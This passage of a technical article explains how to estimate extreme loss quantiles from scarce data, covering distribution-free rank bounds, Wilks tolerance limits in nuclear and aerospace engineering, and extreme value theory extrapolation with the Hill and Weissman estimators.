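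The reason is that the probability depended mostly on the missing part of the tail. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues removed everything above the one-in-a-thousand value from each distribution and recalculated a probability that had been about 1 in 100,000. For Student's t with α of 2.5 or 4, nearly all of that probability disappeared. The sum could no longer include one very large value, and combinations of moderate values almost never made up for its absence.

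Huang and colleagues also derive a rough guide to the amount of data needed. For a heavy-tailed sum of n terms and a target probability p, the sample should be well above n/p. With ten losses a year and p = 0.001, that means well over 10,000 losses, or a thousand years of records. For exponential losses, the corresponding expression gives about 150 losses, or fifteen years. They caution that the argument is intuitive and not fully rigorous. The argument also concerns only whether the estimate is broadly right, a much weaker requirement than an error of 10 percent.

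The problem can also appear without a power law. Huang and colleagues also tried a lognormal with σ = 1, whose tail eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail. For sums of 50 terms and samples of 100,000, its estimates were worse than those for Student's t with α = 5. The tail far beyond the data matters less here than the tail at the size of loss that would produce the extreme total, where a lognormal can be heavier than Student's t.

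It was also hard to judge from a sample how accurate its estimate was. For a probability of about 1 in 100,000, Huang and colleagues used the bootstrap, which redraws values from the same sample, to construct intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time. With normal data, the intervals contained it in more than 90 percent of trials, even for samples of 100 values, although at that size they were enormously wide. With Student's t and α = 4, the intervals missed it far too often until the samples reached about ten million values. Smaller samples usually contained too few of the very large values that produce an extreme sum, and redrawing couldn't add new ones.

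## What can be said with no assumption about the tail

A fitted curve gives only a guess about the large losses that a sample lacks. When data are scarce, a bank could instead report only what follows from counting observations. Such a statement is distribution-free, meaning that it holds for every distribution as long as the observations are independent draws from the same one. The bank would not have to defend a choice between the lognormal and the Pareto, and it would know the error rate of its statement before collecting any data. A supervisor could check the result from the sorted list of losses. With too little data, however, the bank could not give an upper bound.

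### An exact interval from ranks

Counting avoids the unknown density that the large-sample formula needs. Let K be the number of observations above q. If the distribution is continuous, each observation has a probability of 0.001 of lying above q, whatever the shape of the tail. The chance that exactly k of n observations do so is then

n!/(k!(n − k)!) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(n − k)

which is the binomial distribution.

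Suppose a bank has 10,000 losses, so that K averages 10. The fifth-largest loss is above q whenever K is at least 5, and the 18th-largest is no higher than q whenever K is at most 17. The true quantile lies between these two losses whenever K is from 5 to 17, which has a probability of 95.7 percent by the binomial formula. The whole interval is too low in the 2.9 percent of samples where K is below 5, and too high in the 1.4 percent where K is above 17.

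The shape of the tail affects the width of the interval in euros but not these percentages. For the Pareto distribution with α = 2 and a smallest loss of €1 million, the interval typically runs from about €24 million to €46 million, around a true quantile of €31.6 million. For exponential losses with a mean of €1 million, the same two ranks typically give an interval from €6.3 million to €7.7 million, around a true quantile of €6.9 million.

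Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, derive the interval for any quantile and any pair of ranks. In one of their examples, the 85th and 97th values of a sorted sample of 100 enclose the 0.9 quantile with 95.2 percent confidence. They also cite a proof by Robbins that a limit with the same confidence level for every continuous distribution has to be one of the order statistics, which rules out limits based on an average or a fitted curve.

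### The smallest sample that gives an upper bound

A bank that only wants to know how large q could be needs just the upper end of the interval. With 10,000 losses, the fifth-largest is above q with 97.1 percent confidence. With fewer losses, the bank has to use a higher-ranked loss for similar confidence, and eventually it can use only the largest.

The largest of n observations is below q only if all of them are, which has a probability of 0.999^n. For a 95 percent upper bound this must be no more than 5 percent, so

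n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) = 2,994.2

and the smallest sufficient sample is 2,995. A sample of that size contains three exceedances on average, and when three are expected the chance of getting none is about e^(−3), or 5 percent.

| Observations | Confidence that the largest is above q |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 120 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 2,302 | 90% |
| 2,995 | 95% |
| 4,603 | 99% |

The bank with ten yearly totals could use its worst year, €38 million, as an upper bound on the one-in-a-thousand quantile with 1 percent confidence. A hydrologist with 120 years of annual peaks could use the largest peak in the same way with 11 percent confidence.

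A lower bound takes far less data. The largest of ten totals has a 99 percent chance of being below q, so the same bank can state with 99 percent confidence that its one-in-a-thousand year costs at least €38 million. The largest value is still a 95 percent lower bound in samples of up to 51, but larger samples require a lower-ranked value for that confidence level. A small sample can therefore show that a reserve is too small, but not that it is large enough.

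### Wilks's method in engineering

The statistician Samuel Wilks worked out limits of this kind in the early 1940s. Engineers call them tolerance limits and describe them with two percentages. If a value is a 95/95 limit, we can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of the population is at or below it.

Nuclear engineers use them to analyse accidents in which a broken pipe drains the cooling water from a reactor. The metal cladding around the fuel must stay at or below 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95 percent (Kloos and Pointner, 2016, *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion*). Analysts can't stage the accident hundreds of times, so they simulate it. For each run, they draw the uncertain inputs at random and record the peak temperature. If the highest temperature in 59 runs is below the limit, the reactor passes at the 95/95 level.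 By the same arithmetic as before, 58 runs are too few because 0.95^58 is 5.10 percent, just above the 5 percent allowed, while 0.95^59 is 4.85 percent.

The German reactor safety institute GRS introduced the method to the field in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). The required number of runs doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain, which matters when each run is slow. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

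Aircraft designers need to estimate a low quantile, because they worry about unusually weak metal. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Material strength properties and material design values* (1964) requires them to assume a strength that the material reaches with 99 percent probability and 95 percent confidence if a part's failure would by itself destroy a component's structural integrity. If other members could safely take over the load, 90 percent probability is enough.

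At least 299 test results are needed for the smallest to satisfy the stricter standard, since 0.99^298 is 5.004 percent and 0.99^299 is 4.95 percent. Rubadue (2015), in *Statistical Analysis for Static Design Allowable Properties*, gives the same figure for the handbook of metal strengths that most of the industry uses. Under the handbook's rules, 100 specimens are enough if the results fit a Weibull or Pearson distribution, two standard families of curves, so assuming a family removes the need for 199 tests. The 100 specimens must come from ten different melts and ten production lots, because pieces of the same melt tend to resemble one another and wouldn't count as independent draws. The Federal Aviation Administration accepts the handbook's values as proof of compliance in a draft policy, *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook*.

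Both sets of regulators chose a quantile for which a feasible number of tests is enough. The Basel Committee set its standard at 99.9 percent and asked for five years of data, but the same method needs 2,995 yearly totals at that level.

The method has critics within nuclear engineering. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) objects that an analyst who repeats the whole set of runs may get a considerably different maximum, so the result depends on luck. The maximum also tends to be much higher than the quantile it bounds. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), of Idaho National Laboratory, tried the 59-run method on a standard normal distribution, whose 0.95 quantile is 1.645, and got a bound of 2.313, which is 41 percent too high. With 124 runs, an analyst can use the third-largest value as the bound, which reduced the excess to 24 percent. Joucla and Probst (2006), in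 *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, recommend some hundreds of runs now that computing is cheap. Adding runs is easy when accidents are simulated, but a bank can't produce more years of data. For a one-in-a-thousand quantile, even using the second-largest value instead of the largest raises the minimum from 2,995 observations to 4,742.

### Why no other method needs fewer observations

The largest observation is a crude bound, but a more sophisticated rule can't manage with less data. If n is below 2,995, no rule that turns n observations into a finite number can put that number above q at least 95 percent of the time for every distribution. This is true whether the rule fits a curve, trains a neural network or does anything else with the sample. The following argument shows why.

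1. Take any distribution F. Choose a number M so large that the rule, applied to samples from F, almost always gives an answer below M. Such an M exists because the answers are finite.
2. Build a second distribution G by taking slightly more than 0.001 of the probability away from F, evenly across its whole range, and placing it beyond M. The chance of exceeding M is now more than 0.001, so the one-in-a-thousand quantile of G is beyond M.
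3. Draw n observations from G. The chance that none of them comes from the moved probability is just under 0.999^n. In that case the sample is exactly like a sample from F, so the rule almost always gives an answer below M, which is too low.

The rule therefore fails on G with a probability that can be made arbitrarily close to 0.999^n. At n = 2,994 this is 5.001 percent, which is more than the 5 percent that 95 percent confidence allows, so no rule achieves that confidence with 2,994 observations. The largest of 2,995 observations does achieve it, so 2,995 is the minimum.

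Two imaginary banks illustrate the argument. One never loses more than €5 million on a single event. The other is identical except that 0.11 percent of its losses are lawsuits costing €50 billion, so its one-in-a-thousand loss is €50 billion. About a third of samples of 1,000 losses from the second bank contain no lawsuit. Those samples look just like the first bank's, so any method that gives a sensible estimate for the first bank will give the same estimate for the second.

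Assuming that the distribution is smooth doesn't help, because G can spread the moved probability smoothly. Assuming that the average loss is finite, or that losses have a maximum, doesn't help either if the values of the average and the maximum are unknown.

A rule could avoid this problem by sometimes answering "infinity", but it would have to do so most of the time. Any finite answer the rule gives on data from F is nearly 0.999^n times as likely on data from some G, for which it is wrong. If the rule may be wrong at most 5 percent of the time, the share of finite answers on F can be at most 0.05/0.999^n. For 1,000 observations that is 14 percent, even when F is a normal distribution.

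Extrapolation is unavoidable with fewer than 2,995 observations, because any finite 95 percent upper bound on q then relies on an assumption about the distribution, whether or not it is stated. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) makes the general point about machine learning that a region without data provides no information, so any statistical guarantee there requires additional assumptions.

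A weaker guarantee requires fewer observations. Conformal prediction, a method for putting intervals around the output of a statistical model, guarantees only that the next observation will fall inside the interval with a stated probability. With 999 past observations, the next one is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the largest, so the largest of the 999 is a sufficient limit. With fewer than 999 observations, the interval becomes infinite. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) aims to solve this problem with extrapolation.

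That one-in-a-thousand chance is an average over all the samples the analyst might have drawn. The largest of 999 observations is below q in 37 percent of samples. A bank sets its capital from one sample, and if the largest observation in that sample is below q, the bank's risk is higher than one in a thousand every year until it revises the figure.

### How wide a valid bound can be

The largest of 2,995 observations is an upper bound on the 0.999 quantile that fails 5 percent of the time, but it may be very far from the true value. The table compares the two.

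| Distribution | Median bound, as a multiple of q | Multiple exceeded in one sample in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (mean 0) | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| Exponential | 1.21 | 1.59 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 4.3 | 58 |

For the Pareto with α = 1, half of all banks with 2,995 losses would set aside more than four times what they needed, and one in twenty would set aside more than 58 times. The bound would be valid for the 95 percent of banks whose largest loss was at least the true quantile q. No bank could tell from the bound alone how far it was from q.

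More data narrows the gap gradually. With 10,000 observations from the Pareto with α = 2, the fifth-largest is typically 46 percent above the true quantile. In the lognormal example, which required 140,986 observations, the exact interval typically runs from about 9 percent below the truth to 11 percent above it, close to the 10 percent that the large-sample formula predicted. Data alone can therefore set an upper limit on the quantile once there are 2,995 observations, but estimating it to within about 10 percent takes 140,986 in the lognormal example, and that number is specific to that distribution.

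### Assuming a shape without choosing a distribution

Someone with too few observations has to assume something about the tail, but doesn't have to choose a particular family of distributions. In *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models*, Lam and Mottet (2015) assume only that the density is convex beyond some threshold, meaning that the curve falls ever more gently. They then report the worst of all the convex tails consistent with the data below the threshold.

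They regard convexity as a natural minimal assumption because the normal, exponential, lognormal, Pareto and other common distributions all satisfy it. Real losses need not satisfy it. For example, if a bank's records mix card fraud with lawsuits, the distribution of its losses could easily have a second bump far out in the tail.

In one test, Lam and Mottet drew 200 values from a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.5 and asked how likely a value was to fall between 4 and 5. The true probability was 0.0021, and the sample contained no values in that range. Their method gave an upper bound of 0.0088. They also fitted a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard curve for extrapolating tails, and the upper end of its 95 percent interval was 0.0011, about half the true probability.

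In 100 repetitions, the worst-case bound was above the truth 94 times, about as often as intended, while the upper end of the fitted curve's interval was above it only 62 times. Further out, for values between 9 and 10, the worst-case bound averaged 0.0023, about 660 times the true probability of about 0.0000035. The fitted curve's upper limit averaged 0.0001, which is much closer, but it was above the truth in only 37 of the 100 repetitions.

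Lam and Mottet also priced a reinsurance contract using records of 2,156 Danish fires between 1980 and 1990. The contract pays the part of a loss above 50 million kroner, up to a payment of 150 million, and only seven of the fires were large enough to trigger it. The worst-case bound on the average payment per fire was 1.99 million kroner, while the upper end of the interval from the fitted curve was 0.23 million. The average payment would be 1.99 million if 1.3 percent of fires triggered the full payment, but only 0.7 percent of the recorded fires caused losses above 29 million. Lam and Mottet recommend the fitted curve to someone who only wants the right order of magnitude, and the worst-case bound to someone who needs a guarantee.

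If the contract paid the whole excess without a cap, the worst-case average would be infinite, because a convex tail can still place some probability arbitrarily far beyond the threshold. To find how much, let β be the probability beyond the threshold, η the density there and −ν its slope. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, and the tangent at the threshold reaches zero at a distance of η/ν, forming a triangle of area η²/(2ν). At least that much probability must lie within that distance of the threshold. The remaining β − η²/(2ν) could lie anywhere beyond the threshold, spread thinly enough to keep the curve convex.

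q has a finite bound only if this remainder is at most 0.001. In an exponential distribution, the triangle always contains half of the probability beyond the threshold, so an analyst would need to know the exact density and slope at the one-in-500 value before convexity put any limit on the one-in-1,000 value. For a Pareto distribution with α = 2, the remainder can be two-thirds of the probability beyond the threshold, and the analyst would need to know the distribution as far as the one-in-667 value.

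Nobody knows a density exactly from a sample, and in practice convexity by itself doesn't lower the minimum of 2,995 observations. The two-distribution argument still works if G spreads the moved probability with a density that falls in a straight line to zero very far out, because adding that line to a convex tail leaves the tail convex. Convexity is useful for quantities that have an upper limit, such as the probability of an interval or a capped payment, but q has no such limit.

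If an insurance policy can't pay more than €1 billion, then q is at most €1 billion, even without data. Convexity gives a tighter upper bound. The largest of 1,000 losses is above the one-in-333 value with 95 percent confidence, because 0.997^1000 is just under 5 percent. If the density is convex beyond that loss, the worst case is a straight line that reaches zero at the maximum. The chance of exceeding a given loss is then proportional to the square of its distance from the maximum, so the chance falls from 0.003 to 0.001 when 58 percent of the original distance is left. For a largest loss of €38 million, which is typical of the Pareto with α = 2, the bound is about €445 million. A cap at €1 billion would hardly change that Pareto's true quantile, so the bound is about 14 times too high.

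A stronger assumption, which still doesn't fix a distribution, is that the local tail index never falls as losses grow. This is true of the Pareto, the exponential and the lognormal. Take again a largest loss of €38 million among 1,000 and a smallest possible loss of €1 million. With 95 percent confidence, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls by a factor of at least 333 between those two values. Under this assumption, it keeps falling at least as steeply in percentage terms beyond €38 million, so doubling the loss is enough to cut it by the further factor of three needed to reach 0.001. The bound is therefore about €76 million, or 2.4 times the true quantile. That is nearly as close as the typical distribution-free bound of €66 million, which takes 2,995 losses, about three times as many.

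The assumption fails for the bank with the €50 billion lawsuits, because its index drops to zero in the gap between its ordinary losses and its lawsuits. You couldn't detect the failure from a thousand losses that included no lawsuit. Regular variation, the usual assumption for heavy tails in extreme value theory, wouldn't by itself exclude such a gap either, because it restricts the tail only in the limit.

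## Extrapolating with extreme value theory

After the flood of 1953, the Dutch government required the country's sea dikes to be high enough that the chance of the sea rising above them in a given year was 1 in 10,000. Dekkers and de Haan (1987), in *Large quantile estimation under extreme-value conditions*, asked how to estimate such a level from past observations. They conceded that when the probability of exceeding the level is below 1/n, where n is the number of observations, nothing can be done "without imposing extra conditions" on the distribution.

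Their condition concerns only the tail, which they assumed settles into one of a small family of shapes far enough out. They used the gaps between moderately large observations to estimate the gaps beyond the sample, and compared this to a skin graft.

Extrapolating this way uses data that counting wastes. A bank with 10,000 losses has only about ten above its one-in-a-thousand value, but it has a thousand in the top tenth. If the tail has a regular shape, the bank can learn about the rarest losses from all thousand, without modeling the other nine thousand. Engelke and colleagues call the necessary assumptions mild and note that a large majority of well-known distributions satisfy them.

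### The two limit theorems

Two theorems explain why the family of shapes is so small. The first concerns maxima. Divide the observations into blocks of m and keep the largest value in each block. These maxima grow as the blocks get longer, so subtract a number b(m) and divide by another number a(m) to keep them on a fixed scale. If the rescaled maxima approach any limiting distribution at all, other than a single point, then up to a shift and a change of scale the probability of a value no larger than x must be

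G(x) = exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ))

This is the generalized extreme value distribution, and γ is the extreme value index.

The limit is easy to derive for the Pareto distribution with a smallest value of 1. The chance that one observation exceeds m^(1/α) × x is x^(−α)/m, so the chance that none of the m observations does is (1 − x^(−α)/m)^m, which approaches exp(−x^(−α)) as m grows. Shifting and rescaling x turns this limit into G with γ = 1/α.

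The family is small because the maximum of a long block is the largest of the maxima of the shorter blocks within it. For example, the largest flood of a century is the largest of its ten decade maxima. A limiting distribution for maxima must therefore keep its shape when blocks merge into longer ones, and only G does.

The second theorem concerns the excesses over a high threshold u, which are the amounts by which observations exceed it. Under the same condition on the tail, as u rises,

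P(X − u > y, given that X > u) ≈ (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ)

where σ is a scale that depends on the threshold. This is the generalized Pareto distribution, and its γ is the same as in the first theorem. If γ = 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ), the exponential distribution.

The sign of γ determines the kind of tail. A positive γ means a power law with tail index α = 1/γ, as for the Pareto and Student's t. A negative γ means a finite maximum. The normal, the exponential and the lognormal all have γ = 0, although the lognormal's tail is heavy in the sense used here. A few distributions have no γ. For example, if the chance of exceeding x falls only like 1/ln x, no rescaling makes the distribution of the maxima converge to a nondegenerate limit.

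Fisher and Tippett worked out the possible limit distributions for maxima in 1928. In *The coupling method in extreme value theory*, Bobbia, Dombry and Varron (2019) credit Gnedenko (1943) with characterising the distributions that lead to each limit with γ ≠ 0, and de Haan (1971) with the case γ = 0. Balkema and de Haan published the theorem on excesses in 1974, and Pickands followed in 1975.

Each theorem leads to a method. Hydrologists who keep only the highest flow of each year already have block maxima, so they can fit the first distribution to them, with a location μ and a scale σ, and calculate

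q = μ + (σ/γ) × ((−ln(1 − p))^(−γ) − 1)

A bank with a list of individual losses can use the second theorem. This usually makes better use of the data, because a block may contain several large values and taking block maxima keeps only the largest.

### From the largest observations to the quantile

The second theorem is simpler for a heavy tail, where γ is above zero. The chance that an observation above u is also above xu is then roughly x^(−1/γ). The standard procedure has three steps.

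1. Choose a number k and take as the threshold X(n−k), the observation that exactly k others exceed. It estimates the value with exceedance probability k/n.
2. Divide each of the k larger observations by X(n−k), take the natural logarithms of these ratios, and average them. The average is the Hill estimator of γ. It works because the logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean γ when the power law is exact.
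3. Extrapolate with Weissman's formula, estimated quantile = X(n−k) × (k/(np))^γ, using the estimated γ.

The formula combines two estimates, as *Dealing with seasonal variability and inter-site dependence in regional flood frequency analysis* (2017) points out in applying it to floods. The first factor is an empirical quantile from a part of the sample where data are plentiful. The second factor extrapolates from that quantile into the tail. An event with probability p is k/(np) times rarer than one with probability k/n, so under a power law its value is (k/(np))^γ times as large.

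Hill published the estimator of γ in 1975, and Weissman published the extrapolation in 1978. *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* derives the estimator using each of their approaches. Hill assumed an exact power law above a known threshold and made no assumption about the distribution below it. Weissman started from the limiting joint distribution of the k largest observations and arrived at almost the same expression.

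For the ten yearly totals in the first example, with k = 3, the threshold is the seventh-smallest value, €4.7 million, and the larger values are 6.5, 11 and 38. The logarithms of their ratios to 4.7 are 0.32, 0.85 and 2.09, which average 1.088. For p = 0.001, k/(np) is 300, and 300^1.088 is about 496. Multiplying the threshold by 496 gives an estimated one-in-a-thousand yearly total of €2.3 billion, about sixty times the worst year on record.

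That figure is too uncertain to rely on. Bobbia and colleagues give a 95 percent interval whose lower and upper limits are the estimate divided and multiplied by exp(1.96 × γ × ln(k/(np))/√k). Here that factor is about 1,100, so the interval runs from €2 million to €2.6 trillion. With k = 9, the estimate rises to €16 billion.

The generalized Pareto version replaces the Hill estimator with a fitted curve. The analyst subtracts the threshold from each of the k larger observations, estimates σ and γ together, usually by maximum likelihood, and calculates

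q = X(n−k) + (σ/γ) × ((k/(np))^γ − 1)

If σ equals γ times the threshold, as it does for an exact Pareto distribution, this reduces to Weissman's formula. The extra parameter lets the method handle light tails and tails with a finite maximum, but it makes the estimate more variable.

### How much data extrapolation saves

Suppose that the power law is exact above the threshold. Taking logarithms turns Weissman's formula into a sum:

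ln(estimated quantile) = ln X(n−k) + (estimated γ) × ln(k/(np))

The threshold is an empirical quantile with k expected exceedances, so its relative standard deviation is about 1/(α√k), or γ/√k. The logarithms in the Hill estimator each have standard deviation γ, so their average has standard deviation γ/√k as well. Bobbia and colleagues show that the Hill estimator is nearly independent of the threshold in large samples, which means that the variances add up. The variance of the sum is

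γ²/k + (γ²/k) × ln²(k/(np))

A small error in a logarithm is approximately a relative error in the value, so the relative standard deviation of the estimated quantile is

γ √((1 + ln²(k/(np)))/k)

and ε is twice that.

Suppose a bank has 10,000 losses from a Pareto distribution with α = 2, so γ = 0.5, and uses the largest k = 1,000. For p = 0.001, np is 10 and k/(np) is 100, whose logarithm is 4.6. The formula then gives an ε of about 15 percent, compared with about 32 percent for the empirical quantile, which is based on ten exceedances. The bank would need about 4.5 times as many losses for the empirical quantile to match the extrapolation. Reaching the earlier target of 10 percent error takes about 22,000 observations when the bank extrapolates from the top tenth of its sample, and nearly 100,000 when it uses the empirical quantile.

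The contrast is greater further into the tail. For p = 0.00001, a sample of 10,000 has a 90 percent chance of containing no exceedance, and the empirical quantile is the largest loss. The formula still gives an ε of about 29 percent. Making the event a hundred times rarer only doubles the error, because the error depends on the logarithm of k/(np).

Extrapolation also makes it possible to use samples too small to give an upper bound without assumptions. With 1,000 losses and k = 100, ε is 47 percent at p = 0.001. With 100 yearly totals, k = 20 and the same γ, the estimate is within a factor of about 3.3 either way, which is too imprecise for most purposes but far better than the ten-year example.

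How much extrapolation helps depends on how far down the sample the power law extends. If k equals np, the logarithm is zero and the formula gives the error of the empirical quantile. If k is ten times np, extrapolation is as accurate as the empirical quantile would be with only 1.6 times as much data. If k is a thousand times np, the factor is about 20. As long as the power law is exact, increasing k never makes the error larger, so the bank would want to use every loss that follows the power law.

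### Choosing k

Real tails follow a power law only approximately, and the approximation usually gets worse closer to the middle of the distribution. A large k reduces random variation but brings in observations that don't fit the power law, which biases the estimate. Reducing k has the opposite effect.

*Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator* analyses tails for which the chance of exceeding x is approximately

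c x^(−α) (1 + d x^(−β))

The term d x^(−β) is the departure from a power law, and β controls how fast it shrinks as x grows. For a threshold u, the Hill estimator has a bias of about −dβu^(−β)/(α(α + β)), however many observations lie above u.

A simple example is the Pareto distribution with α = 2 shifted to start at 0, for which the chance of exceeding x is (1 + x)^(−2). The shift doesn't change α and hardly matters for very large values, but a sample of 10,000 doesn't reach very far into the tail. The table compares the typical error of Weissman's formula for this distribution with the error ε that the exact-power-law formula gives for γ = 0.5.

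| k | ε at p = 0.001 | Typical bias | ε at p = 0.00001 | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 1% too high | 70% | 16% too high |
| 300 | 20% | 7% too high | 47% | 41% too high |
| 1,000 | 15% | 34% too high | 29% | 147% too high |

The estimate is worst with k = 1,000, even though the stated error is smallest there. The average Hill estimate is 0.64 instead of 0.5, and the extrapolation magnifies the difference. An analyst who put 0.64 into the error formula would report an ε of 19 percent at p = 0.001, still much less than the bias. With k = 100 there is almost no bias at that level, but using the method is equivalent to having only about 1.6 times as much data, instead of 4.5 times.

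The general theory describes the bias with a second-order condition. Let U(t) be the value with exceedance probability 1/t. For a heavy tail, U(tx)/U(t) approaches x^γ as t grows. The second-order condition describes the speed of this convergence with a function A(t) that shrinks to zero roughly like t^ρ, where ρ is zero or negative. *On the Impact of Approximation Errors on Extreme Quantile Estimation* (Pere, Avelin and colleagues, 2024) gives the Hill estimator's bias in large samples as about A(n/k)/(1 − ρ) and its standard deviation as about γ/√k. The usual confidence intervals rely on √k × A(n/k) being close to zero, so that the bias is small compared with the random error.

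An analyst who knew A could calculate the k that minimizes the mean squared error in γ. In the shifted Pareto example, the formula gives a k of only about 120 to 150 out of 10,000 observations. But the analyst has to estimate A too, and A describes the part of the tail with the fewest data. In 1985, Hall and Welsh proposed a method that adapts k to the data, and statisticians have published many others since.

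Even with the best k, the estimate of γ can improve slowly as n grows. According to *Asymptotics of the Hill-Weissman Estimator*, its smallest possible mean squared error falls like n^(−2β/(α + 2β)). For the shifted Pareto this is n^(−1/2), so halving the typical error takes sixteen times as much data rather than the usual four. If β is close to zero, the error hardly falls as n grows.

A generalized Pareto curve avoids the bias in this example because the shifted Pareto is itself a generalized Pareto distribution. But the variance of the estimated γ is then (1 + γ)²/k instead of γ²/k, which is nine times as large for γ = 0.5. With k = 1,000, carrying the variances through to the quantile gives an ε of about 23 percent at p = 0.001 and about 63 percent at p = 0.00001. Extrapolation then reduces the data needed at p = 0.001 by a factor of about 2 instead of 4.5. That loss seems acceptable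 for protection against something as innocuous as a shift, but the generalized Pareto curve doesn't protect against other kinds of departure.

Peng and Qi (2006), in *Confidence regions for high quantiles of a heavy tailed distribution*, tested how often intervals based on extrapolation contain the true quantile. They drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 values from each of six heavy-tailed distributions and constructed 90 percent intervals for values of k from 20 to 300. For comparison, they calculated a distribution-free interval, which at p = 0.001 contained the true quantile in only 60 percent of samples. An interval that can't extend past the largest observation could hardly do better, since the largest of 1,000 values is above the true quantile only 63 percent of the time. For most choices of k, the extrapolated intervals were closer to the intended 90 percent.

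The accuracy of the coverage depended on k and on the method. Besides the standard interval, Peng and Qi tried a likelihood-ratio interval and one based on data tilting. Tilting takes a candidate value for the quantile and reweights the observations as little as possible to make the fitted tail give that value. The interval consists of the candidates that need little reweighting. This interval generally had the most accurate coverage and was less sensitive to a large k.

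They also applied all three methods to the 2,156 Danish fire losses, for which earlier analyses had put the tail index α between 1 and 2. Extrapolating from the hundredth-largest loss gives a one-in-a-thousand loss about 46 times as large if α = 1, but only about 7 times as large if α = 2.

Errors in the recorded amounts can also matter, since banks estimate some of their losses and hydrologists estimate many of their peak flows. Pere and colleagues prove that the standard large-sample results still hold if √k times the largest recording error is small compared with the threshold. For k = 1,000 and a threshold of €3.2 million, the largest error should be well below €100,000. This condition is sufficient but probably stricter than necessary, because an error of a few million in one enormous loss barely changes the average of a thousand logarithms.

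### How far beyond the data

The error formula alone puts almost no limit on extrapolation. Bobbia and colleagues show that Weissman's estimate approaches the true quantile only if ln(np)/√k approaches zero. They describe this condition as a limit on how small p can be, but it is a loose one. With 10,000 observations from an exact power law, γ = 0.5 and k = 1,000, the error stays below 50 percent down to an exceedance probability of about 1 in 70 million.

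Departures from the power law are the main constraint on extrapolation. Two tails that are almost indistinguishable at the threshold can be far apart at a value a thousand times rarer, and the shifted Pareto's bias grew from 34 to 147 percent between p = 0.001 and p = 0.00001. de Valk (2016), in *Approximation of high quantiles from intermediate quantiles*, notes that statisticians have long known that the first-order limit is of little use by itself when p is of the order of 1/n or smaller. The limit theorem describes what happens when the threshold rises and the ratio k/(np) stays fixed. In practice the sample restricts how high the threshold can be, and the ratio is large, so analysts add an assumption about how fast the tail approaches its limit.

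This weakens the claim that the assumptions are mild. The limit theorems support only the mild assumption that the tail eventually approaches a power law. To put a 15 percent error on an estimate, a bank also has to assume that its tail is already very close to a power law at the thousandth-largest of 10,000 losses and stays close far beyond the largest one.

Tails with γ = 0 are harder in some ways. The corresponding method fits an exponential distribution to the excesses over the threshold. For a standard normal distribution, extrapolating from the top tenth with this method typically gives 3.46 for the one-in-a-thousand value, when the true value is 3.09, and 5.6 for the one-in-100,000 value, when the true value is 4.3. *Asymptotic behavior of the extrapolation error* finds that distributions with γ = 0 fall into three groups, which differ in the conditions under which the exponential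 method's relative error vanishes. By contrast, the error of Weissman's formula behaves in the same general way for every tail with γ above zero. Engineers use such methods to estimate hundred-year floods and storms from yearly maxima, and *On the extrapolation limits of extreme-value theory for risk management* concludes that the range over which these methods can extrapolate may be very limited, depending on the distribution.

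The lognormal is especially hard to extrapolate, because it has γ = 0 but looks like a power law over a wide range. For the lognormal with σ = 2, Weissman's formula applied to the top tenth of 10,000 observations typically gives about twice the true one-in-a-thousand value and sixteen times the true one-in-100,000 value. With the top hundredth, the typical estimate is only 3 percent too high for the one-in-a-thousand value, but still more than double the true one-in-100,000 value.

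Some statisticians have therefore looked for assumptions better suited to long extrapolations. *Bias-reduced extreme quantiles estimators of Weibull-tail distributions* (2011) multiplies the threshold by a power of ln(1/p)/ln(n/k). That ratio is 3 when extrapolating from the top tenth to the one-in-a-thousand value, where Weissman's is 100. De Valk proposes a broader condition that covers Weibull tails, power laws and the lognormal. It treats the logarithm of the quantile as a regular function of ln(1/p), which only doubles when p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

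Extrapolating over a greater range reduces accuracy. De Valk's basic result guarantees only that the logarithm of the exceedance probability is right to within a small percentage in the limit. If that logarithm is off by up to 10 percent for a one-in-10,000 value, the true probability could be anywhere from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 25,000. A dike builder might accept that margin, but it is much wider than the 15 percent in the earlier example. De Valk regards larger errors over longer distances as unavoidable in principle unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

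### Recent methods

Much recent work estimates extreme quantiles that vary with the circumstances of each observation. A flood planner may want the one-in-a-thousand flow for a particular amount of rainfall, for instance, but few past days will have had similar rainfall. Engelke and colleagues describe a common two-stage approach. Ordinary quantile regression first estimates a moderately high quantile for each set of circumstances. A generalized Pareto distribution then describes the excesses over that quantile, with σ and γ allowed to vary with the circumstances. Researchers now estimate that variation with random forests, gradient boosting and neural networks, which can handle many variables at once. These methods interpolate among circumstances that resemble past ones, but extrapolation beyond the largest observations still depends on the limit theorem.

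In *Existence and consistency of weighted maximum likelihood estimator for extreme quantile regression*, Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to block maxima. They use a random forest to give more weight to blocks with similar circumstances, then fit a generalized extreme value distribution to the weighted maxima. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow, if the limit theorem applies in each set of circumstances and some technical conditions hold. They tested the method on simulated data and on losses of US stock portfolios. They describe the choice of a threshold or block size as delicate in such methods.

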